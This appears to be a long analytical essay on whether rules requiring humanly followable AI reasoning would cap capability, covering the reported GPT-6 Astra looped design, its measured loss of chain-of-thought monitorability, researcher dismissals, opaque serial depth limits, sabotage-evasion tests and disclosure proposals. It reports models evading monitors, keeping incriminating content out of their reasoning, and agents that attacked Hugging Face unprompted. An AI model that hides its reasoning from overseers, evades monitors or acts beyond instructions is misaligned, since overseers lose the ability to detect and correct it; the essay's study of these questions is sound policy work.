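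The tax may also fall. Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions about its answer made it easier to monitor, and developers need to ask them only when something looks suspicious. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that encourages a model to keep information relevant to its output in its reasoning. The training restored much of the monitorability that researchers had deliberately removed from some models, and improved it in unmodified models. If this training reduces capability only slightly, developers could keep the larger model and still monitor it well.

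### Why none of these results establishes a cap

The 60% and 80% scores in OpenAI's maths experiment fit two explanations. The checkable model might lag by a constant factor, so that with several times the compute it would reach 80% and keep improving. Or it might have reached its ceiling at 60%. Only measurements with more compute could distinguish the two.

Even if a series of measurements levelled off, that would not confirm a cap. A cap limits every system that complies with the rule, including those built by methods nobody has tried, while an experiment tests one method at a time. Kim and Lee raised accuracy from 22.3% to 56.9% on the same task by changing the method. If the translations are as checkable as they appear, the lower figure was far below the ceiling for checkable solutions. Researchers can refute a proposed cap by building a legible system that exceeds it.

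The unrestricted figure is uncertain too. Coconut is an early attempt at latent reasoning, and its weak results in maths may be a poor guide to what latent reasoning could do after years of investment. Today's measurements could therefore understate how much capability models lose by reasoning in readable words as easily as they overstate it.

The nearest thing to evidence about a cap comes from the part of the OpenAI experiment in which Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier. Training worked when the verifier had between about a 60th and a 1,000th of the prover's compute. At a 10,000th, training became unstable, and the prover ended up weak and hard to follow. The researchers suspect that a verifier can be too limited to check the work, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings. If they are right, a system can become too capable for a reader of fixed ability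 to check. Making the prover larger while keeping the verifier the same would test this more directly than the accuracy gaps measured so far.

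## GPT-6 Astra and the 2026 dispute over hidden reasoning

On 1 September 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model could do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later, and it took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A rule requiring AI reasoning to be humanly followable, if in force that September, might have kept the most capable model of the day off the market.

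### What OpenAI has confirmed

According to The Information, Astra uses recurrent depth, the looped design described earlier. OpenAI hasn't denied this. Kahn reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026) that OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several colleagues complained that the story had unduly alarmed safety researchers. They said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, which implies that Astra does loop. Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later.

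The official documents added little at first. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's reasoning models learn to produce a long chain of thought but does not mention the architecture. Six days after the release, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still classed the design as a rumour. Other reports claimed that OpenAI had limited how much of the model's output people could see in order to make the model more capable. The company had not confirmed this by 5 September, according to TNW (2026).

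The looping is reasonably certain, but the only evidence for its extent is OpenAI's own statements. Outsiders don't know how many layers Astra has, which ones repeat, or how often.

### Within a factor of two of GPT-4

Pachocki wrote in a post quoted by Understanding AI that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He seems to mean opaque serial depth, measured in layers, with repeated layers counted each time.

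Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the number of layers a model runs through should matter more than whether any of them repeat. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. Each extra layer let the model do more reasoning before it wrote anything, and nobody complained. OpenAI never disclosed the number for GPT-4, so Alexander supposes 120 for that model and 180 for Astra. Anthropic could have built an ordinary transformer with 180 separate layers. It could do as many steps of unwritten reasoning as Astra, and nobody would call it recurrent.

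The table shows the fewest tokens that different models would have to write while working through the earlier example of a plan that needs 1,000 layers of processing in sequence, based on Alexander's guesses.

| Design | Layers between tokens | Runs needed | Fewest tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 120 | 9 | 8 |
| Astra | 180 | 6 | 5 |
| Twice GPT-4's depth | 240 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4's layers looped ten times | 1,200 | 1 | 0 |

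Within Pachocki's limit, a model still has to write during a plan of this length, but it can do more of the smaller pieces of reasoning without writing them down. A task that needs 200 layers would take GPT-4 two runs, with something written in between, while a model with 240 layers could finish it in one run without writing down any of its reasoning.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much a model can achieve in them. Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 completed 20% of such tasks (an invented figure), Astra would complete 68%. Developers have improved training methods a good deal since GPT-4, so each layer probably does more useful work than it used to. Pachocki's figure is an upper limit on how many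 steps Astra can take unseen, but people who worry about hidden plans will also want to know what Astra can accomplish in those steps.

Alexander also asks why anyone who can loop layers twice wouldn't loop them a million times. Part of his answer is that loops use up compute. Suppose a compute budget allows 10,000 tokens at 120 layers each. At 240 layers each, it allows about 5,000. The model gets the same total of 1.2 million layers of sequential processing either way, but with looping, more of that processing happens between tokens, which may make each token better. Alexander infers that OpenAI found the best balance somewhere between two and four loops.

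### Where a small step might lead

Several of the safety experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about its successors and imitators. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

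They have some reason to expect this. Looping adds depth at little extra cost, and customers are complaining about the price of frontier models. Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy by training their own models on the output.

Pachocki's limit looks reassuring partly because he measures depth from a fixed point, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. On his figures, depth has at most doubled in the three and a half years since. At that pace, going from 240 layers to 1,000 would take about seven more years. The critics expect something closer to what would happen if each new model only had to stay within a factor of two of the last one. Depth could then go from 120 layers to 240, 480 and 960 in three releases, and each step would look modest.

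Alexander doubts that developers can yet move all of a model's reasoning into hidden loops. Transformers learn to reason partly from written human reasoning, and nobody yet knows how to train one to loop until it has solved a problem. This seems right about current methods, and it makes a sudden disappearance of the chain of thought unlikely. A gradual decline is harder to rule out, because developers could go well beyond two loops without needing an unlimited number, and a better training method would remove the obstacle.

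Pachocki also fears that labs will give up readable reasoning, but he blamed the coverage. TNW quotes him as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". A rival who believes that OpenAI got ahead by giving up readable reasoning has a reason to do the same, even if the belief is false. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI had been discussing possible concrete standards with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). Kokotajlo had urged him to lead such an effort, with careful technical specifications. The two seem to want the same standard but to disagree about whether Astra has already made it harder to achieve.

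### How far monitorability fell

OpenAI found in its own tests that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reported that the system card calls the decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability "substantial". According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

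These results come mostly from tests where people told the model to avoid detection, so they show what it can do but give little evidence of what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. That fits the argument from necessity, according to which a model still has to work out the hardest plans in written text.

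OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. This is encouraging, but if the system that raises the flags relies even partly on the chain of thought, a model whose chain of thought reveals less will draw fewer flags without behaving any better. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it against the limits of monitoring and the model's awareness of being tested.

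Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, gave Kahn a practical example of why readable reasoning matters. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being told to, and investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to reconstruct what happened. If the chains of thought had been less informative, investigators might have had little evidence beyond the agents' actions.

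### "An Alien Mind"

Three days after the release came Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), which explains why OpenAI had relied on chain-of-thought monitoring in the first place. If developers reward a model for its results and leave its reasoning alone, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI therefore kept the reasoning of its first such model, o1-preview, out of users' sight, so that nobody would feel pressure to train it to look presentable. (Pachocki gives preventing imitation by competitors as a secondary reason.)

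He then reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes them harder to separate from the reasoning developers meant to leave unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Third, better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, makes models much smarter when they write no reasoning. None of these causes is a change in architecture, and in his reply to The Information he had also expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture.

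Pachocki expects progress in AI to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring". This is close to the moving gate described earlier, except that his gate doesn't require legible reasoning. He hopes to train monitors with direct access to a model's internal numbers. If these worked well enough, a system could pass the gate even if no person could read its reasoning. He also sees a strong reason to keep building smarter models quickly, because people will need them for defence against other AI. He doesn't think this excuses recklessness, and he hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards.

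### Three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang had been pressing for an industry-wide commitment to monitorable reasoning before OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October. This background comes mainly from a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs able to reason for longer without writing. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included Pachocki, and by August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal. After The Information's story, OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was the source. They found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing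 messages with him on Signal.

OpenAI says the investigation confirmed that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, broken company policy and destroyed the trust their work depended on. The company denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns or speaking out, and its research leaders say they encourage internal debate on such questions. A spokeswoman said that the company hadn't approved Signal for this use, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

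The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They say OpenAI gave them different reasons. It told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to study the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was part of his job. It told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. It told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. She replies that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked OpenAI to remove it, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself. Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information.

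An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right, but the question about Astra doesn't depend on that, because OpenAI itself reports that the model is harder to monitor. The two sides are also close on policy, at least in words. In their letter, the researchers oppose any further loss of monitorability while companies rely on it for safety. OpenAI's research leaders replied that preserving it requires an industry-wide commitment that includes OpenAI. The letter is more specific about what a company would have to give up, and by its standard Astra's release is hard to defend unless OpenAI had another safeguard to rely on.

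### Four causes of the decline

On 10 November Pachocki and 14 colleagues, including Korbak, published a study of what makes a model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Korbak had done his work on it before his dismissal. The study examines the effects of pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data generated by other models. It covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to Inc. Russia.

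The researchers measured two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought, since a model that can reason without one may leave its plans out of the text. The second is controllability, or how far a model can shape its chain of thought. Earlier in the year, the company had described models' weakness at this as reassuring for safety in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

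Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. These findings support both sides of the September argument. The critics were right that architecture, which Pachocki's essay had left out, can matter, but the problem would exist even without architectural changes, as Pachocki said.

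It is less clear how much the proxies reveal about actual concealment. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. A model's ability to edit its reasoning also doesn't show that it intends to deceive. Still, the trend has continued with the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is better than Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to the OpenAI safety report quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

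The finding about pretraining points to a more troubling cap on capability than the one about architecture. A company can stop looping layers and look for gains elsewhere, but it can't so easily stop improving pretraining, which Pachocki regards as the main source of a model's intelligence. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he tracks pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. On the company's test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and is below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.2 for a model at 0.8. If every such improvement also lets models do more without writing out their reasoning, a rule that kept monitorability at its present level would eventually block the main route to greater capability,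 unless developers found a way to restore the lost monitorability.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* describes extra training that restored monitorability in test models. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. But the researchers had made the test models less monitorable themselves, by training one to write shorter reasoning, one against a monitor, and one on specially written documents. None had lost monitorability through recurrent depth or stronger pretraining, so it is unclear how much the method would improve Astra's monitorability.

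Later in November, Pachocki himself proposed that developers agree not to go beyond set levels of perplexity and other measures until their ability to monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that these limits would be awkward to apply, because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, and because perplexity can miss what later training adds.

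### Whether hidden reasoning put Astra ahead

Only some legibility requirements would have excluded Astra. A rule requiring readable text would probably have allowed it, because it still writes a chain of thought that people can read. A ban on looped designs would have excluded it, as would a rule that no new model may be harder to monitor than the one before. But excluding Astra would have lowered the frontier of AI capability only to the extent that neither OpenAI nor anyone else could build an equally capable model within the rule.

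Estimates of what looping contributes differ widely. Alexander asked Claude Fable to guess how much a model would gain from doubling its depth by looping, and it guessed 0.03 of a generation, compared with 0.25 for doubling the number of real layers. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 by 29 months, so 0.03 of a generation is less than a month of progress. Kahn mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would make the cost factor k for a ban on looping between 2 and 10. If the saving applied to training, and training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the ban would delay progress by 5 to 17 months. Both estimates are weak evidence, since one is a chatbot's guess and the other comes from unnamed studies of models that may be nothing like Astra.

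Astra improved greatly on its predecessor. Raschka found it likely the best model he had used, and cites a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The 99.9% overstates the gain, because that run used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% for Astra on its standard setup. That is still a large gain, and recurrent depth may account for some of it. But OpenAI improved the pretraining and the reinforcement learning at the same time, and a benchmark score can't separate the effects of these changes.

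Astra's lead on the broader Epoch index looks ordinary. Its September score was four points above the June record, and three months of progress at the normal rate would have added 3.5. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Astra, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the Claude model as about level with OpenAI's newer model. If looping gave OpenAI an advantage, it was too small or too short-lived to stand out on this index.

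Anthropic hasn't disclosed how its models are built, so Claude is weak evidence that legible systems can keep up. Its models may be ordinary transformers, in which case Anthropic matched a looped model without looping. They may also loop, or have many more distinct layers, in which case both Claude and Astra do a lot of unwritten reasoning. Or they may be ordinary transformers that took more compute to train, in which case legibility required extra compute that the scores don't reflect. Fable 5.1 had much lower odds than Astra of solving problems without a chain of thought, which suggests that it depends more on writing. But it came second in that test, so it may also do more unwritten reasoning than most models.

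Researchers could find out by training two models on the same data with the same compute, one with loops and one without, and comparing their capability and monitorability. Repeating this at several model sizes would show whether the gap grows. OpenAI is well placed to run the experiment, and may already have run something like it when deciding how much looping Astra should have.

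## Which wordings of the rule would limit capability

Some legibility requirements would have kept GPT-6 Astra off the market, but others would not. Lawmakers could require an explanation after each decision, reasoning that a person can follow, an architecture with little room for hidden reasoning, a passing result on a sabotage test, or only a published report. These rules would affect capability very differently.

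### Explaining decisions afterwards

Under a duty to explain, a developer can build any system as long as people can get an explanation of the decisions that affect them. The European Union has had such a duty since 25 May 2018, when its General Data Protection Regulation took effect. If a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by computer, such as refusing a loan, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Four months earlier, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, had written on Twitter that the EU was about to make deep learning illegal by requiring algorithms to explain their output. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all modern AI, and nobody could fully explain how a large network reached a particular answer.

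Deep learning stayed legal under the duty, which covers only fully automated decisions with serious effects on individuals and so excludes most uses of neural networks. Lawyers also disagreed for years about whether it entitled anyone to an explanation of a particular decision or only to a general description of the system. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about a month, mainly over how OpenAI had collected personal data and the lack of age checks. OpenAI restored the service without making the model any easier to explain.

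The EU Court of Justice settled much of the disagreement in February 2025, in a case involving the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. Neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because customers couldn't be expected to understand them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

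Telling someone which inputs would have changed a decision is nearly the opposite of making a system write out its reasoning. A lender can tell an applicant that an income of €1,900 instead of €1,700 would have been enough, even if nobody knows how the network works. The lender only has to run the network again with different inputs. Trying ten values for each of 50 inputs takes 500 runs, which takes little computation with a credit model.

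American credit law is somewhat stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down has to give the specific main reasons, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in a 2022 circular that this applies however complex the algorithm is, so a lender can't use a model for these decisions if it can't give accurate reasons for them. The bureau added that a lender may rely on an after-the-fact approximation of the model's reasons only if it can confirm its accuracy.

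Giving accurate reasons for a model's decision can be hard. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or moved house in the past year, and an applicant has done both. Changing either fact alone would not change the refusal, so a lender that tests one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Testing pairs of inputs would reveal the reason, but a model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs to test, and 19,600 groups of three.

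A circular only explains how the bureau interprets the law. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so lenders can't count on a circular lasting. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and a regulation under it, so withdrawing a circular doesn't remove that duty.

A duty to explain mostly places a small burden on credit scoring. The American version could have a larger effect if the most accurate model relied on thousands of weak signals, none of which was a main reason for its decision. Lenders would then have to use a less accurate model, and if no explainable model could ever match the most accurate one, the rule would cap accuracy in lending. It would not limit what developers could build for other purposes.

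Such a duty is poorly suited to systems that do more than make decisions about people. If an AI agent spends a day rewriting software, knowing which input would have changed the result is of little use. Many supporters of legible AI also want to stop harmful plans, and an explanation given afterwards comes too late for that.

### Following the reasoning behind every output

A much stricter rule would forbid any output unless a person could follow the reasoning that produced it. Read literally, this would forbid today's language models, with or without loops. A model that multiplies 7 by 8 in a single pass leaves no reasoning to follow. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who studies how to interpret models' internal states, points out that long written reasoning has the same problem, because each token comes from an internal computation that the text doesn't fully capture. Lawmakers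 would have to require something looser, such as written reasoning that includes every step a reader would need.

Even the looser rule could be severe for agents, because it applies to every output. A company could put a filter on a system that answers questions and hold back any answer whose reasoning people couldn't follow. If 2% of answers failed, users would lose 2% of the answers. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so one failure can stop the whole task. If each step has a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance of finishing without a failure is

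```
100 steps:   0.98^100 = 13%
500 steps:   0.98^500 = 0.004%
```

The agent could look for another way to do a step that failed, so the real loss would be smaller. The rule would still restrict long tasks the most, and the most capable systems may be most useful for those tasks.

A developer could instead train the model to reason legibly from the start. Redwood Research considered adding such a requirement to its measure of hidden reasoning but, with some hesitation, decided against it. Developers can't know before training how much pressure they will need to keep the reasoning readable, and rewarding clean English may make the reasoning less faithful. Redwood does see a case for light pressure. If the reasoning drifts into strange language more or less by accident, a small correction might keep it readable without making it less faithful.

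Paraphrasing a model's reasoning can help show whether the model depends on hidden meanings in the text. Redwood describes a second system that rewrites each stage of the reasoning and removes anything without a clear meaning to people. For example, it could replace a 20-digit number with no apparent source with a different random number. If the model performed just as well afterwards, it would probably be reasoning with the ordinary meaning of its words.

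Running this check all the time would take a lot of compute, because the model would have to process the rewritten text instead of reusing its stored calculations. Rewording can also moderately reduce the performance of current models, though some evidence suggests that training helps. And a model could pass nearly every check but still use a private code on the rare occasion when it mattered.

Safety may not require legible reasoning for every output. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can support a case that a system is safe without being completely faithful, and that latent reasoning unrelated to the stated thoughts is acceptable when the task isn't dangerous. A rule based on this view could apply only to actions that could do serious harm, and not to how a model solves a chess problem. Someone would then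 have to identify the harmful actions, preferably in advance.

Of the five wordings, this one is the most likely to set a fixed limit on capability, especially if one person has to follow the reasoning unaided. If a team with AI tools may do the reading, the rule is closer to a limit that rises as those tools improve.

### Limiting the architecture

A rule could forbid designs that make reasoning easy to hide, without restricting the reasoning itself. The simplest version would ban latent recurrence, the feedback that neuralese depends on, but "recurrence" is hard to define in a law. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, usually passes a hidden state from one token to the next. Redwood notes that a computer can do the same calculation in parallel, with only moderately more sequential steps than a comparable transformer needs. A ban on "recurrence" would cover Mamba when it ran token by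 token but perhaps not when it ran in parallel, although the answers would be the same.

Lawmakers could instead use a number called opaque serial depth. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures it by breaking a model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers and counting the longest chain of operations between one readable point and the next. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because the computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

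Their example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero.

```
First hidden layer:    multiply (1), remove negatives (1)                  = 2
Second hidden layer:   multiply (1), add four (2), remove negatives (1)    = 4
Output:                multiply (1), add four (2)                          = 3
Opaque serial depth                                                        = 9
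```

Running the second hidden layer three times instead of once would add eight steps, for a depth of 17. Making both hidden layers twice as wide would add only two, because adding eight numbers takes one more step than adding four.

Depth also rises when developers make ordinary models larger. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Gemma 3, a family of Google models that don't loop.

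| Model | Parameters | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

A legal maximum of 10,000, counted this way, would allow the third model and forbid the fourth, even though the fourth is just a larger version of the same design.

Developers could get around some of this by making models wider instead of deeper. For a standard transformer with L layers, Redwood gives the approximation

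```
depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)
```

where d is the width, meaning how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. Both logarithms are rounded up. With 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens, the depth is 9,300. Doubling the width raises it to 9,700, while doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,600.

Developers could also use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of 4,096 for one such model with 91 billion parameters. The same automatic method gave 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses about as many parameters per token. Neither alternative fully replaces extra layers, because a wider model can do more at once but would have to write more text to do more steps in sequence.

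The effect of a maximum depth would depend heavily on where lawmakers set it. Redwood finds that the depth of open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, and developers split it between larger models and more data in the usual way, depth will rise by about 22% a year. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A maximum of twice that, 34,000, would leave such models about three and a half years of growth, and a maximum of 170,000 would leave about 11 years. Closed models may be deeper, in which case they would reach the limit sooner.

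Either maximum would immediately exclude long chains of latent reasoning. If a model with a depth of 17,000 fed its internal numbers back to itself for 1,000 steps, its depth would be 17 million. Lawmakers who mainly want to prevent this can set a generous limit, but that would allow modest looping like Astra's, which OpenAI says leaves the depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A limit strict enough to exclude Astra would probably soon restrict deeper ordinary models.

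The law would also have to specify how to calculate depth. Finding a network's true minimum depth is too hard, so researchers calculate upper bounds instead. For Gemma 3 1B, the automatic calculator gives 5,728, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' hand calculation gives 4,490, and Redwood's rules give 1,954. Redwood suggests reporting a model's depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method for both.

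Depth can be misleading even when it is counted consistently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a high depth largely because each of its 61 layers twice runs a repetitive calculation that keeps certain numbers in balance. These calculations add 12,200 steps, but each handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so the model could not use them for hidden planning. Redwood calls counting these steps a flaw in its definition and thinks companies could justify exceptions case by case.

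The measure can also miss hidden reasoning. Redwood treats a token as readable if the model first learned its meaning from human text or similar material, the developer hasn't added symbols with no such meaning, and nobody has deliberately turned the tokens into a code for something else. The last condition is meant to stop a developer from translating internal numbers into text and back and calling the result readable. But ordinary reinforcement learning can make the text unintelligible without increasing the measured depth, so a model could meet the limit even if nobody could understand what it wrote.

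Redwood accepts this weakness so that a company can calculate the depth before it starts training. It wants companies to track and report the depth, but does not propose a maximum.

In theory, an architecture limit does not cap what a model can do. Merrill and Sabharwal's result implies that a shallow model can carry out long computations if it writes enough intermediate steps. How much extra writing this would take is unknown, and the amount might rise quickly as tasks get harder.

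In July 2026, Potts attended a workshop on monitoring chains of thought where some participants favoured banning recurrent designs. He would rather see better tools for monitoring internal states. He argues that a model does hidden computation for every token anyway, so overseers who only read the text will eventually miss something important. He admits that someone in his field would be expected to reach this conclusion, and he isn't confident that current tools are good enough.

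Potts's argument is a good reason not to rely on a ban alone, but a ban could still help, because limiting the depth of hidden reasoning leaves overseers less to find by other means. Redwood doubts that tools for reading internal states can fully replace the chain of thought, and expects them to work less well on larger models. If Redwood is right, Potts's alternative may not be ready when developers need it. But if the tools improve quickly, a permanent ban would exclude designs that people could by then monitor.

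### Testing whether monitors still catch sabotage

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposed a different commitment in 2026, under which AI companies would use a model internally only if it couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could read the chain of thought, examine the model's internal numbers, or interpret the model in any other way the company does in practice. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement from the companies, perhaps calling for legislation, instead of an immediate ban.

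Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes how such a test could work. Testers give the model an ordinary task, such as fixing a program, and a harmful side task to complete in secret. They may tell it to avoid the monitor, search for better instructions, or train it to hide what it is doing. Because the test measures what the model can do when it tries, a model that would never choose sabotage could still fail.

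Hubinger thinks the hardest detail to settle is how much help and training to give the model. A model that gets too little might seem unable to evade the monitor when it could, while too much might make the test measure a skill that the testers taught it. He wants the help and training to match how much practice at evading monitors the model could realistically get in its normal training.

Someone also has to set the pass mark, and Korbak and colleagues noted in 2025 that it was unclear how much monitorability would be enough for safety. Even if monitoring caught 99% of sabotage attempts, 100 independent attempts by copies of the model before anyone intervened would leave a 63% chance that at least one went unnoticed.

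A company whose model fails the test can improve the monitor, undo whatever made the model harder to monitor, or leave the model unused. Hubinger accepts that the test is in some sense a capability-based gate, but says a company can always pass it with better interpretability and monitoring. One commenter supported the plan but still saw it as something of a capability cap. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as they grow, even if nobody trains them to hide anything, so the test could block ordinary scaling whenever monitoring fell behind.

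In the terms used earlier, this is a moving gate. Hubinger is right that no model would be permanently forbidden, since a good enough monitor would make any model acceptable. Whether people can build that monitor is an empirical question. If interpretability research stalled, the gate would stop moving. The gate should still be easier to pass than a rule requiring legible reasoning, because the monitor can be a machine and only has to detect the sabotage, so nobody has to understand how the model thinks.

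Another commenter thought the plan was better than no commitment but doubted that companies would enforce it. Companies can run the test only after training the model, when they have spent a great deal of money and their staff want to use it. The staff could argue that the testers had pushed the model too hard, or that the test didn't resemble real use. If the architecture was to blame, the proper remedy might be to retrain the model from scratch, but the commenter expected companies to make a cheaper repair and declare the problem solved.

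The same commenter objected that sabotage tests cover only misbehaviour people already know to look for, whereas reading a chain of thought can reveal something nobody expected. For both reasons, the commenter wanted companies to agree on architecture as well, before training began.

One argument in the discussion was that people can more easily get a design dropped once they can show that it has made models harder to monitor. The commenter answered that this evidence might come too late, because a design that makes hidden reasoning improve faster might make little difference at first. Suppose a model's score on hidden reasoning rises by 10 points per generation with the old design and by 13 with the new one, and testers can detect only differences larger than 5 points. They would miss the 3-point gap after one generation and detect the 6-point gap after two, but by then the company might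 have built its tools and plans around the new design.

This is a strong argument against relying on the test alone. But an architecture rule alone would miss a decline in monitorability caused by better pretraining, which OpenAI's research found could improve hidden reasoning. A company that agreed to both would accept the drawbacks of the architecture limit as well as the test.

### Publishing the evidence

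Redwood's own proposal, published on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, would not forbid any model. Companies would report how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and publish a policy on how they trade monitorability against performance. They would also share evidence about monitorability and let outside experts check it. The reports would cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including research prototypes. Including prototypes matters because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built a major product on it.

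Redwood recommends opaque serial depth partly because a company can report it without publishing its architecture. Outside evaluators could check the figure by interviewing employees, who would also have a way to report false claims. Companies could also compare how much a design change improves a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index with and without a chain of thought. Suppose a one-point gain without a chain of thought usually comes with a one-point gain with one. A new design that added eight points without a chain of thought but only two with one would be improving hidden reasoning disproportionately, whatever its opaque serial depth.

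*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends similar disclosures. Developers would give outsiders access to chains of thought and report relevant facts about the architecture, how natural and faithful the reasoning is, and how well monitoring works. Much of this is already feasible. The paper's abstract describes an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that none of them covered the full set of indicators, but that each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer.

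Disclosure would require some staff time and reveal some company secrets, but it would not directly limit capability. Indirectly, it could lower or raise capability. A company might drop a design if it expected criticism. Or its rivals might learn that the best model was unusually deep and copy it, starting the kind of race that Pachocki feared press reports would cause.

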